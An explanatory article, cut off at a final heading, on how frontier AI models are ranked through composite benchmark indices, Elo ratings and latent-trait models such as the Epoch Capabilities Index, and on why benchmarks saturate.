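# Ranking frontier AI models by benchmark indices and coding competitions, and what the rankings show about general capability

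## What is a ranking of AI models made of?

A ranking of AI models orders them by how well they did on a set of tests or in a series of contests against one another. The models near the top are *frontier models*, meaning the most capable ones available at a given time. In late 2026, most of them come from Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (GPT) and Google (Gemini).

On 27 October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that runs its own tests of other companies' models, published version 5 of its Intelligence Index, a *composite index* that combines nine tests into one score per model. Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 58, GPT-6 Astra scored 57, GPT-6.1 Sol 55, and Google's best entry, Gemini 4 Argon, 50. Eight weeks earlier, Artificial Analysis (2026) had ranked Claude Fable 5.1 first with 66. The top score fell because the company had replaced several of the tests or made them harder, not because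 models had got worse, so a score means little without its date and test version.

### Model, harness and effort

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. In the simplest kind, the model reads a question and answers it. HLE-Diamond, one of the nine tests in the index, has 1,000 hard questions, half on reasoning and half on knowledge, which models answer without tools. Other benchmarks need an *agent*, a model that works in steps, using tools such as a command line, until it finishes a task. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has 66 such tasks, in areas like system administration, data processing and security.

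A language model on its own only produces text, so it needs other software to run the commands it writes, return the results and end the run. This software is called the *harness*, and it also gives the model its tools, instructions and limits. For Terminal-Bench 4.0, Artificial Analysis uses a harness called mini-swe-agent, which gives the model a command line and at most 500 steps. For AA-Briefcase, the company's own benchmark of long office projects, it uses Stirrup, which gives the model a tool for running code and a "finish" tool for submitting files, but no internet access. Graders look only at what is submitted through the finish tool, so a model that did excellent work but never called the tool would get no credit. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from January 2026, says that anyone who tests an agent is testing "the harness and the model working together".

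The *effort setting* controls how much a model reasons before and while it acts. Anthropic's documentation page *Effort* lists five levels for its recent models: low, medium, high, xhigh and max. The setting affects every token the model produces, including those in private reasoning, tool calls and the final answer. A token is a fragment of text, and developers usually charge by the token. The setting guides the model without imposing a strict token budget. At low effort, the model still thinks about hard problems, but less than it would at higher levels.

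A model's effort setting can change its score a lot. In version 5 of the index, Claude Opus 5.5 scores 35 at low effort and 58 at max, at $0.98 and $10.04 per task. That 23-point difference is nearly three times the gap between Anthropic's best entry and Google's. At low effort, Opus 5.5 scores a point below Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's model for fast, high-volume work, at max effort. The effect is much smaller in ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), a set of results on the ARC-AGI reasoning tests. Claude Opus 5 scores 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 at both high and max effort, and on ARC-AGI-2 it scores 88.3% at high and 90.4% at max.

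Headline scores usually come from the highest effort setting, which is often not the one people use. Opus 5.5 runs at medium by default. For Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic advises against max in ordinary work because it often improves only a little on xhigh, and suggests it mainly for testing the limits of the model's ability. A ranking at max effort therefore compares the most each model can do.

So each row of a ranking is a model in a harness at an effort setting. Some labels include all three. In July 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave joint first place on its coding index to "Claude Opus 5 (xhigh) with Claude Code", where Claude Code is Anthropic's own harness. Less specific labels can confuse readers. An earlier snapshot of *Comparison of AI Models across Intelligence, Performance, and Price*, which used version 4.1 of Artificial Analysis' index, listed Claude Opus 5 in both first and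 second place, at max and xhigh effort. Artificial Analysis' page for Claude Fable 5.1 counts that single release as "5 models", one per effort setting.

Occasionally a row also contains a second model. When Artificial Analysis tested Fable 5.1, requests that tripped Anthropic's safety filters went to older Claude models, which produced about 4% of the output. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes how this rerouting forced testers of the earlier Fable 5 to choose between trying to measure the model by itself and measuring the product a customer gets, including refusals and substitutions.

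### Scores on fixed tasks

One way to rank models is to give them all the same tasks and count their successes. Anthropic's guide calls each attempt at a task a *trial* and the logic that scores it a *grader*. A grader can be a program (for example, one that tests whether repaired software works), another AI model working from a list of criteria, or a person.

The commonest score is *pass@1*, the share of trials that succeed when each trial gets one try. If $p_i$ is 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for a wrong one, and there are $k$ attempts in all, then

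$$\text{pass@1} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i$$

A model's output can vary between runs, so an agent may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Testers therefore repeat runs. Artificial Analysis runs each of the 66 Terminal-Bench tasks three times, for a total of 198 attempts, so one more or one fewer success changes the score by about half a percentage point. Repetition reduces the effect of chance in individual runs, but not the effect of chance in which 66 tasks the set includes.

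Two relatives of pass@1 look similar and mean quite different things. *pass@k* is the chance of at least one success in $k$ tries, and *pass^k* is the chance that all $k$ succeed. Take an agent that succeeds 75% of the time. Its chance of three successes in a row is 0.75³, about 42%, while its chance of at least one success in three is about 98%. Those are three honest numbers for one agent, and a reader who compared one developer's 98% with another's 75% might be looking at a tie. (The arithmetic assumes the same 75% on every task. If the agent always solves half the tasks and solves the other half every second time, pass@1 is still 75%, but the figure for three in a row rises to 56%.)

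The scoring rule matters about as much as the number of tries. GDP.pdf, another part of the index, has 100 tasks on long professional documents, with roughly 13 criteria per task (1,275 in total). A model gets credit for an attempt only if it meets every criterion for the task. The best score in October 2026 was 33%. If a model had a 92% chance of meeting each of 13 criteria, independently of the others, it would meet all 13 about a third of the time, but the same work would score 92% with partial credit.

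A tester also has to decide who may see the tasks. Public tasks can end up in a model's training data. This is called *contamination*, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) warns that it can inflate scores. The usual defence is a *private test set*, with tasks or answers that outsiders never see. Private sets or held-out answers account for 60% of version 5 of the Intelligence Index, the first version in which they are the majority. However, outsiders cannot check private questions for mistakes. Scores can also depend on who does the testing. Stanford HAI notes documented cases of models doing worse in independent tests than in their developers' own reports.

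### Contests and the Elo formula

The other method compares models with each other instead of scoring them against an answer key. Two models do the same task, their results are compared, and a statistical procedure turns many such comparisons into ratings. On the Arena leaderboard, people vote between models. On GDPval-AA, a benchmark of professional tasks, an AI judge compares two anonymous submissions. In a *code arena*, programs written by the models compete in a game, and the rules of the game determine the winner without a judge.

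The ratings usually come on the scale that the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo devised for chess. If model A has rating $R_a$ and model B has rating $R_b$, the expected chance that A beats B is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_b - R_a)/400}}$$

with a draw counting as half a win. Rearranged, the odds on A are $P/(1-P) = 10^{(R_a - R_b)/400}$, so every 400 points of lead multiply the odds by ten.

| Rating gap | Odds on the stronger model | Chance of winning |
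|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 29 | 1.2 to 1 | 54% |
| 100 | 1.8 to 1 | 64% |
| 200 | 3.2 to 1 | 76% |
| 400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |

The 29-point row comes from GDPval-AA, where on 1 September 2026 Artificial Analysis had Claude Fable 5.1 in first place with 1,853, ahead of Claude Opus 5 with 1,824. With that gap, the leader would be expected to win about 54 comparisons in 100. The confidence intervals of the two ratings overlapped, so even that small edge was not certain. Gaps at the top are often this small. In March 2026 the best models of Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI stood at 1,503, 1,495, 1,494 and 1,481 on the Arena leaderboard, which gives the first an expected win rate of 53% against the fourth. In early 2023, OpenAI's best model led Google's by 205 points on the same leaderboard, enough to be expected to win more than three comparisons in four.

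Only the differences between ratings are meaningful. Adding 1,000 to every rating leaves the chances given by the formula unchanged, so whoever runs the list has to choose a fixed point for the scale. Artificial Analysis sets GPT-5.5 at medium effort to 1,000 on AA-Briefcase, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at max effort to 1,600 on the current GDPval-AA, so a rating of 1,700 on one can't be compared with 1,700 on the other. For the same reason, it is a mistake to express a lead as a percentage of a rating. Stanford HAI does this when it puts the best closed model 49 points, or 3.4%, ahead of the best model with downloadable weights. The percentage depends on where the scale's zero is. It is more useful to know that a 49-point lead corresponds to winning 57% of the time.

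A model's score on fixed tasks doesn't change when a new competitor appears, whereas its rating is always relative to the pool of opponents and, if there are judges, to their preferences. A ranking can also combine scores and ratings. For example, Artificial Analysis rescales the Elo ratings from AA-Briefcase and averages them into its index along with ordinary test scores.

### One set of results, three winners

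Once the scores are settled, someone has to decide how to combine them. In an invented example, three models, Ash, Birch and Cedar, take three tests, each scored out of 100.

| | Coding | Science | Office work | Average | Tests won | Cost per task | Points per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 90 | 60 | 60 | 70 | 1 | $4.00 | 17.5 |
| Birch | 50 | 64 | 63 | 59 | 2 | $2.00 | 29.5 |
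| Cedar | 60 | 50 | 49 | 53 | 0 | $0.50 | 106 |

Ash has the best average because of a very large lead in coding. Birch wins two of the three tests, by margins of 4 and 3 points. Cedar wins no test and has the lowest average, but it gives by far the most points for the money. Each of the three developers could therefore claim first place without misreporting any numbers. The choice of tests matters too, because without the coding test Birch would also have the best average.

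In the October 2026 index, Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest average and won the most tests, three of nine, while five other models won the remaining six. The order changes when cost is considered. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 55 to Opus 5.5's 58 but cost $1.27 per task, about an eighth of Opus 5.5's price.

### What people conclude from a rank

People base three claims on a model's first-place ranking. The weakest is that the model did better than the others on these tests, in this harness, at this effort setting. The ranking alone supports this claim if the gap in scores is larger than the noise.

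Writers often go from a model's scores to the claim that it is more capable in general, without explaining the step. In July 2026 The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* cited an index score of 61, among other results, and called Opus 5 the most capable AI model available. The same article put the model's hallucination rate, a measure of how often it gives a wrong answer when it lacks the right one, at 50%. Developers make such claims too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* calls the model the most intelligent in the world and cites, among other scores, 98% on the hardest tier of the FrontierMath mathematics benchmark. By late October it was one point behind Opus 5.5 on the Intelligence Index. A claim of general capability holds only if the test results also predict how well the model does a great deal of work that nobody tested.

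The strongest claim is that the leading models are close to artificial general intelligence (AGI) or have reached it. It requires all the assumptions of the second claim, plus a threshold for AGI, and people who use the term disagree about where that threshold is.

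## How do scores on many benchmarks become one number?

The simplest method is a weighted average. Someone picks the tests, gives each one a share of the total, multiplies every score by its share and adds up the results. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index works this way. The Epoch Capabilities Index instead treats a model's scores as signs of an ability that nobody can observe directly, and estimates that ability statistically.

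### The weighted average

Artificial Analysis gives four categories equal weight in version 5 of its index. The table shows how it divides each category's share among its tests, and which model led each test when the company published this version on 27 October 2026.

| Category | Test | What the model does | Weight | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | Long office projects | 15% | Claude Sonnet 5.5, Elo 1,812 |
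| | AutomationBench-AA | Workflows across simulated business apps | 5% | Gemini 4 Argon, 78% |
| | GDP.pdf | Tasks on long professional documents | 5% | Muse Wonder Full, 33% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to real open-source software | 15% | Claude Opus 5.5, 46% |
| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Computing tasks at a command line | 10% | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 67% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | Research workflows at a command line | 15% | GPT-6 Astra, 63% |
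| | CritPt v2, hard subset | Research-level physics problems | 10% | GPT-6 Astra, 72% |
| General | AA-Omniscience 1.1 | Questions of fact | 15% | Claude Opus 5.5, 48 |
| | HLE-Diamond | Hard reasoning and knowledge questions | 10% | Claude Opus 5.5, 68% |

Averaging only makes sense if all the scores are on the same scale. Most of these tests already give a percentage, but two need some conversion, which Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* sets out. AA-Omniscience enters the average in two parts: the share of correct answers, at 10%, and one minus the hallucination rate, at 5%. (The 48 in the table is on the test's own scale and doesn't enter the average directly.) AA-Briefcase produces an Elo rating, which the company converts with the formula

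$$\text{clamp}\left(\frac{\text{Elo} - 500}{2000}\right)$$

"Clamp" means that any result below 0 becomes 0 and any result above 1 becomes 1. A rating of 500 or less therefore scores 0, and a rating of 2,500 or more scores 1. Claude Sonnet 5.5's rating of 1,812 becomes (1,812 − 500) / 2,000 = 0.656. At a weight of 15%, that adds 9.8 points to its index score. Artificial Analysis freezes each model's rating when it adds the model to the index, so later competitions don't change the score.

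Dividing by 2,000 determines how much a lead in a contest counts compared with a lead on an exam. A 400-point Elo lead, which means odds of ten to one, adds 3 points to the index. To gain 3 points from FrontierCode, which has the same 15% weight, a model has to raise its score by 20 percentage points. If the company had divided by 1,000 instead, the same Elo lead would add 6 points, as long as neither rating hit the limits. So a test's influence on the ranking depends on both its official weight and how widely it spreads the models out.

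### How new tests changed the gap

An *open-weight* model is one whose developer lets anyone download the trained network. In version 4.3 of the index, the best open-weight model was 3 points behind the leader. In version 5, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which scored 46, 12 points behind Claude Opus 5.5. Moonshot had not yet released the model's weights at the time.

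Four tests account for about 11 of the 12 points between Opus 5.5 and Kimi, based on the scores Artificial Analysis published. Opus 5.5 leads by 68% to 37% on HLE-Diamond, which is worth 3.1 index points, by 59% to 34% on Terminal-Bench-Science, worth 3.75, and by 61% to 45% on the CritPt subset, worth 1.6. No open-weight model, including Kimi, scored above 28% on FrontierCode, compared with 46% for Opus 5.5, so that test adds at least 2.7 points. All four tests are either new in version 5 or replacements for older versions. The two models score about the same on the other five tests, which carry half the weight and which version 4.3 also used in some form.

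The new tests may simply be harder in ways that matter for this comparison, or they may favour the kinds of work Anthropic and OpenAI train for. The index scores can't distinguish between these two explanations. It seems less likely that open-weight models had trained on public test questions and that the new private tests exposed this, because more than half of the 12 points come from HLE-Diamond and Terminal-Bench-Science, neither of which is among the index's private tests. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress and runs the Epoch Capabilities Index, does cite some evidence that developers of open-weight models tune them to benchmarks more aggressively.

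Some of the widening may come from how Artificial Analysis selected the questions. The full CritPt v2 has 70 problems, and the index leaves out the 30 that seven frontier models solved on all five attempts. If Opus 5.5 and Kimi would both get all of those 30 right, they would score about 78% and 69% on the full set, and leaving those problems out would widen the gap between them from 9 points to 16.

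The order of the models can also change between tests in the same category. Kimi has the best score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, but it is at least 18 points behind Opus 5.5 on FrontierCode, the other coding test.

In July 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) counted six companies with models scoring between 51 and 60 on version 4.1 of its index. In October, only Anthropic and OpenAI had models above 50 on version 5. Part of that change came from stronger models that both companies had released in the meantime.

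### Weights are a judgement of value

No experiment can determine how much each test should count in an index, because that depends on what someone wants the model for. Artificial Analysis has changed its weights several times in 2026. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) deliberately moved weight towards agentic work and gave 20% to GDPval-AA, more than to any other test. It halved that weight in September and removed the test from the index in October. The weight of CritPt, a physics test, has risen from 6% in June to 10% now.

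The company also publishes indices for particular fields, which reuse many of the same tests. According to Artificial Analysis' *Indexes*, the Legal Index uses AA-Briefcase, HLE-Diamond, GDP.pdf and AutomationBench-AA. The Engineering Index combines AA-Briefcase and HLE-Diamond with four coding and science tests.

If one model beats another on all nine tests, it ranks higher whatever the weights are, but if each wins some, the order depends on the weights. Opus 5.5 finished one point ahead of GPT-6 Astra overall, leading by 4 percentage points on FrontierCode and trailing by 4 on Terminal-Bench-Science. Moving 12.5 percentage points of weight from FrontierCode to Terminal-Bench-Science would cancel a one-point lead. Both overall scores are rounded, so the true lead could be smaller, in which case a smaller shift would be enough.

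Individual tests also have weights within them, which are easier to miss. On HLE-Diamond, reasoning and knowledge count equally. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both score 78% on reasoning, but Opus scores 58% on knowledge and Astra scores 50%, so Opus's lead comes entirely from knowledge. A user whose model can look things up might not care much about that lead.

The day after version 5 came out, Lambert (2026) argued in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* that people know much more about how to raise scores than about how to create meaningful benchmarks for the best models.

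### When models have taken different tests

A weighted average needs every model to take every test. When the tests change, someone has to run the older models again or leave them out. Globaia, which publishes a chart of AI progress since 2023, used the Intelligence Index until November 2026. Version 5 of that index included scores only for the newest models, so Globaia switched to the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

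The ECI is a *latent-trait model*, meaning a statistical model that explains scores by an unobserved ability for each test-taker and a difficulty for each test. Researchers in education developed this approach, under the name *item response theory*, to compare students who had sat different exams. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied it to AI models. Google DeepMind, whose models are among those compared, funded the paper, and two of its five authors work there, though Epoch AI's *Overview* describes the index itself as an independent product. The equation is

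$$\text{score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

Here $C_m$ is the capability of model $m$, $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$, and $\alpha_b$ is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The curve has the same shape as the Elo formula, with the benchmark in place of the opponent.

The slope determines how quickly scores rise as models improve. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08, and the ARC-AGI reasoning test has a slope of 0.21. A model with a capability of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, while a model at 150 should score 59% and 72%. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 35 points of capability on WeirdML but about 13 on ARC-AGI. The steeper test is better at separating models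 near its difficulty but worse at separating those far above or below it.

Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which left about four-fifths of the 6,802 possible entries empty. Their program starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, and predicts the 1,324 known scores. It then adjusts all the numbers together to minimize the squared errors, with a small penalty on extreme values. Fitting takes a few seconds. The program uses no information about when a model came out, how much computing power its training took, or which tests are hard. It rates a test as hard if capable models do badly on it, and a model as capable if it does well on hard tests.

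The data don't determine the scale. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling them all and halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues therefore gave WinoGrande, a commonsense test from 2019, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. The ECI instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. As with Elo ratings, only the differences between scores are meaningful.

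### An example with two benchmarks

Suppose that three invented models, Larch, Rowan and Yew, have the following scores on an easy test and a hard one.

| | Easy test | Hard test | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larch (2023) | 50% | not taken | 50% |
| Rowan (2025) | 88% | 27% | 57.5% |
| Yew (2026) | not taken | 50% | 50% |

The plain average puts Rowan first and the other two level, which is unfair to Yew, because its 50% came from a harder test. To use the equation, suppose that both tests have a slope of 0.1 and set the difficulty of the easy test at 120. Turned around, the equation gives capability from a score $s$:

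$$C_m = D_b + \frac{1}{\alpha_b}\ln\frac{s}{1-s}$$

1. Larch scores 50% on the easy test, so its capability equals the difficulty, 120.
2. Rowan scores 88% on the easy test. The logarithm of 0.88/0.12 is about 2, and dividing by 0.1 gives 20, so Rowan is at 140.
3. Rowan scores 27% on the hard test. The logarithm of 0.27/0.73 is about −1, so Rowan is 10 points below the test's difficulty, which must be 150.
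4. Yew scores 50% on the hard test, so it is at 150.

Yew is now 10 points ahead of Rowan and 30 ahead of Larch, though Yew and Larch never took the same test. The fit also predicts the missing scores, about 95% for Yew on the easy test and about 5% for Larch on the hard one. Anyone who still has access to the models could check these predictions.

The results here depend on Rowan, the only model that took both tests. If Rowan was unlucky on the hard test and should have scored 38%, the test's difficulty would drop to 145 and Yew's rating would drop with it. If many models had taken both tests, such errors would partly cancel out. The example also assumed that the slopes were known. Otherwise, the four scores would have to determine seven unknown numbers, or five after fixing the scale. For this reason, Ho and colleagues leave out any model with results on fewer than four benchmarks.

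Real models show the same pattern. In data from Epoch AI, GPT-5 mini at medium effort has an ECI of 142. It scored 78% on a mock version of the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, and 19% on FrontierMath. GPT-5 nano, whose ECI is about 3 points lower, scored 8% on FrontierMath. A single capability number can fit both of GPT-5 mini's scores because the mock AIME's difficulty is below 142 and FrontierMath's is above it.

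A shared scale also lets researchers compare leads from different years. Epoch AI found that GPT-4 stayed in first place for roughly a year after its release in March 2023. The second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months.

### Missing scores and hidden weights

A latent-trait model estimates an AI model's capability from the available scores and does not count missing scores as zeros. The estimate still depends on which scores exist, and developers often choose which results to publish. If they leave out the bad ones, their models will look more capable than they are. Epoch AI tries to limit this by running some tests itself and by using independent leaderboards, which report both good and bad results.

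Ho and colleagues looked for signs of this kind of selection, or of models tuned to particular tests, by estimating capabilities separately from recent benchmarks that AI companies had publicly reported and from those they hadn't. The reported benchmarks gave estimates 0.12 units higher on average, on a scale where the best models were gaining about 0.55 units a year. The difference was not statistically significant, but with only 9 benchmarks in one group and 10 in the other, the comparison could easily have missed a moderate effect.

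When almost every model scores close to zero on a new, hard test, the scores provide little information about how hard it is, and Ho and colleagues think the fit probably overestimates its difficulty.

Tests can also have too few models in common for their scores to be compared. According to the online reference page *Epoch AI*, Anthropic runs its own version of the index with about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Few models have both internal and public results, so Anthropic's scores can't be compared directly with Epoch's.

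In a latent-trait model, nobody sets the weights by hand, but some benchmarks still affect the result more than others. One extra point of capability raises an AI model's expected score $s$ on a benchmark by about $\alpha_b\,s(1-s)$. On ARC-AGI, that is about 5 percentage points for an AI model that scores 50%, and 1 percentage point for one that scores 95%. An AI model's estimated capability therefore depends most on its scores on steep benchmarks (those with a high $\alpha_b$) whose difficulty is close to its capability.

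The choice of tests also affects the result. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves and entering them separately would roughly double its weight in the fit, even though the questions and answers would be the same. A collection with many mathematics tests will reward models that are good at mathematics, and they think their own collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. The ECI also leaves out tests with Elo ratings, because its equation needs scores between 0 and 1. Artificial Analysis includes one such test, but had to invent a conversion rule. A latent-trait model therefore moves the value judgement from the weights to the choice of benchmarks, where it is harder to see.

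Adding data, such as a new benchmark, can also slightly change the ECI of a model that nobody has retested, because Epoch fits all the models together. An ECI value therefore needs a date, just as an Intelligence Index score needs a version number.

### Epoch's Bayesian version

In November 2026 Epoch kept the equation but changed how it estimates the numbers in it. Emilia Álvarez and Alexander Barry write on Epoch AI's *Alexander Barry* page that Epoch made the change because the new method gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty and allows direct comparisons between models.

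The Rosetta Stone paper estimated one best value for each capability. Its error bars showed how far that value could move before the fit became 5% worse, but they didn't give the probability that the true value was inside the bar. The new version of the method is *Bayesian*. It starts by assuming that all capabilities within a wide range are equally likely, then uses the scores to work out which combinations of capabilities, difficulties and slopes are plausible. According to Epoch AI, the standard run draws 4,000 such combinations. A model's ECI is its average capability across them, and the published interval covers the middle 90%.

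Each combination includes every model, so comparing two of them is straightforward. If model A is ahead of model B in 3,600 of the 4,000 combinations, the probability that A is more capable is 90%, provided that the equation and its assumptions are right. Looking at whether two intervals overlap is a much cruder test. For example, Epoch AI puts Gemini 2.5 Pro at 144.6, with a 90% interval from 142.6 to 147.3, and OpenAI's o3 at 147.1, with an interval from 145.3 to 148.5. The intervals overlap, but o3 is still more likely to be ahead. (The gap is small in any case. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so 2.4 points is about two months of progress.)

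The Bayesian version also treats errors differently. A least-squares fit gives a miss of 5 percentage points the same weight at any expected score. The Bayesian version assumes that scores vary most around 50% and less near 0% and 100%, and it allows some benchmarks to be noisier than others. Suppose that scores on some test typically miss by 10 percentage points when the expected score is 50%. At an expected score of 99%, the typical miss would then be only 2 points. A model that falls 5 points short would therefore be unremarkable at 50% but surprising at 99%.

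Epoch now requires at least four scores between 10% and 90% before it gives a model an ECI, because scores near 0% or 100% provide little information about capability. With a slope of 0.1, a rise from 50% to 52% corresponds to less than 1 point of capability, while a rise from 97% to 99% corresponds to about 11 points.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 have no intervals because they fix the scale. All the other intervals describe positions relative to these two models, so the lack of an interval doesn't mean that Epoch knows either model's ability exactly.

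### The Artificial Analysis Progress Index

Artificial Analysis launched a latent-trait index, the Progress Index v1, on the same day as version 5 of its Intelligence Index. The Progress Index applies item response theory to the company's own evaluations so that readers can compare models released years apart. The company's *AI Trends* page uses the Progress Index for charts of progress over time, which show each model at its highest-scoring effort setting. The page still uses the Intelligence Index for charts of each company's leading model.

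| | Intelligence Index v5 | Progress Index v1 | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Weighted average | Latent-trait model | Latent-trait model |
| Source of scores | Artificial Analysis' own tests | Artificial Analysis' own tests | Epoch's tests, leaderboards and developers' reports |
| Tests | Nine | Artificial Analysis' evaluations | 41 benchmarks |
| Main use | Comparing current models | Trends over time | Trends over time |

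The Progress Index's scores all come from one company, which chose the harnesses and settings, so they are easier to compare. The ECI draws on a wider range of sources, but some of its outside scores come from different harnesses, so part of the difference between two models' scores may come from differences in testing.

### What breadth buys

A composite index depends less on any single test than a single-benchmark ranking does. No test has more than 15% of the weight in version 5 of the Intelligence Index, so if contamination raised a model's FrontierCode score by 10 percentage points, its index score would rise by only 1.5 points.

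Combining tests can also improve predictions. Ho and colleagues compared their capability estimates with models' *time horizons*, the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes people. They fitted the relationship on about 60% of the models and checked it on the rest. The capability estimates explained 85% of the variation in time horizons (on a logarithmic scale). The median for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data for the same check was 62%. A few benchmarks did better than the combined estimate, but on far fewer models.

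The rate of progress they found barely changed when they removed benchmarks at random. Over 100 trials, the median rate was 0.54 units a year, against 0.55 with the full set. This is good evidence that no single benchmark drives the trend. It can't rule out a bias that most of the benchmarks share, because a random subset of a collection that leans towards mathematics will usually lean the same way.

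The same problem limits what nine tests can tell us. If each test's score had a typical error of $\sigma$, and every pair of errors had a correlation of $\rho$, the typical error of the weighted average would be

$$\sigma\sqrt{\rho + (1-\rho)\sum_i w_i^2}$$

where $w_i$ are the weights. For version 5, the sum of the squared weights is 0.125. If each test had an error of 4 points and the errors were independent ($\rho = 0$), the index would have an error of only 1.4 points. If the correlation were 0.5, the error would be 3 points, about what an average of two independent tests would give. The 0.5 is only an illustration, but there are several reasons to expect errors in the same direction. About 65% of the weight is on tests in which the model runs code or works at a command line. Three of those tests, with 40% of the weight, use the company's own harness, Stirrup, so a model that happens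 to work badly with Stirrup would lose points on all three. GPT-5.6 Luna checks the answers on HLE-Diamond, and in August 2026 Artificial Analysis made it the grader for AA-Omniscience too.

A tenth test at the command line would therefore add less new information than a very different kind of test. Artificial Analysis tests visual reasoning, speech and languages other than English, but reports those results separately and leaves them out of the index.

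## Why do benchmarks stop telling the best models apart?

A benchmark can rank two models only if their scores differ by more than chance would produce. Researchers call a benchmark *saturated* when it can no longer rank the best models, but they have often used the word loosely, sometimes for a test on which models matched people and sometimes for one with scores close to 100%. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when the top models' scores are both too close together to separate statistically and near the highest score the benchmark allows.

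If only the first condition holds, Akhtar and colleagues call the benchmark *stagnated*. The best models score about the same but still get a lot wrong, so a better model could pull ahead later. Saturation and stagnation are often hard to tell apart because nobody knows exactly where a benchmark's ceiling is. If 6% of the answers in the key are wrong, a perfect model will score about 94%. On the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, some automatic checks reject working solutions, so scores can level off while models are still improving.

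Matching people plays no part in this definition, since two models can both beat people and still be far apart.

### A saturation index

Akhtar and colleagues measure how tightly the top five scores on a benchmark cluster. They start with the standard error of each score, which is roughly how far the score would typically move if the test had used a different set of similar questions. For a score $s$ on a test with $n$ questions, they use

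$$SE(s) = \sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{n_{\text{eff}}}}, \qquad n_{\text{eff}} = n^{0.5}$$

They then divide the gap between the first and fifth scores by the standard error of that gap, and turn the result into an index between 0 and 1:

$$R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{\sqrt{SE(s_1)^2 + SE(s_5)^2}}, \qquad S = e^{-R^2}$$

If the first and fifth models have the same score, $R$ is 0 and $S$ is 1. If their scores are many standard errors apart, $S$ is close to 0. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation "very high" when $S$ is at least 0.9, "high" from 0.7, "moderate" from 0.3, "low" from 0.01 and "very low" below that.

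The textbook formula for the standard error uses the number of questions, $n$, but Akhtar and colleagues use an effective sample size, $n_{\text{eff}}$, equal to the square root of $n$. Their benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and with the full $n$ the biggest tests would have tiny standard errors and would hardly ever count as saturated. This practical choice has a large effect on the results. Suppose the best model scores 94% on a 1,000-question test and the fifth-best scores 92%.

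| | Square root of *n* | Full *n* |
|---|---|---|
| Effective number of questions | 32 | 1,000 |
| Standard error of the gap | 6.4 points | 1.1 points |
| *R* | 0.31 | 1.75 |
| *S* | 0.91 | 0.05 |
| Category | Very high | Low |

The same two scores can therefore make a benchmark look almost useless at the top or hardly saturated at all, depending on the sample size used in the index. Akhtar and colleagues tested the effect of this choice across their collection. Switching to the full $n$ kept the benchmarks in much the same order from most to least saturated (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18% stayed in the same category. The index is therefore a reasonable way to compare benchmarks, but a "high" or "low" rating means little without the sample-size rule.

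The category names also make benchmarks sound better at separating models than they are. By the usual 95% test, a gap must be at least 1.96 standard errors to count as real, which corresponds to an $S$ of 0.02. Nearly all of the "low" range is above 0.02, where the gap is too small to pass. In the example, the gap is slightly too small even with the full $n$.

Both models answer the same questions, but the formula also treats their scores as if they came from separate sets. Comparing the models question by question can make a small gap much clearer. On the 1,000-question test, the best model gets 60 questions wrong and the fifth-best gets 80 wrong. If all 60 are among the 80, the best model correctly answers 20 questions that the other misses, and the other correctly answers none that the best model misses. That would almost never happen by chance. If the two models' mistakes are unrelated,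 those counts are about 75 and 55, which is much weaker evidence. If a leaderboard publishes only total scores, readers can't tell which case applies.

Finally, $S$ doesn't test the second condition in the definition. Akhtar and colleagues use the best score so far as a stand-in for the ceiling, so the leader is always at the ceiling, however low its score. For example, *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*, a DeepLearning.AI article from January 2026, gives the top three scores at the time on the physics benchmark CritPt as 11.6%, 9.1% and 4.6%, on 71 problems. Calculated from those three scores instead of five (a variation Akhtar and colleagues also try), $S$ is about 0.75, or "high". But the benchmark had only stagnated. By October the best model solved 72% of a harder selection of problems from CritPt's revised version, though with a tool for running code.

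### Which benchmarks saturate?

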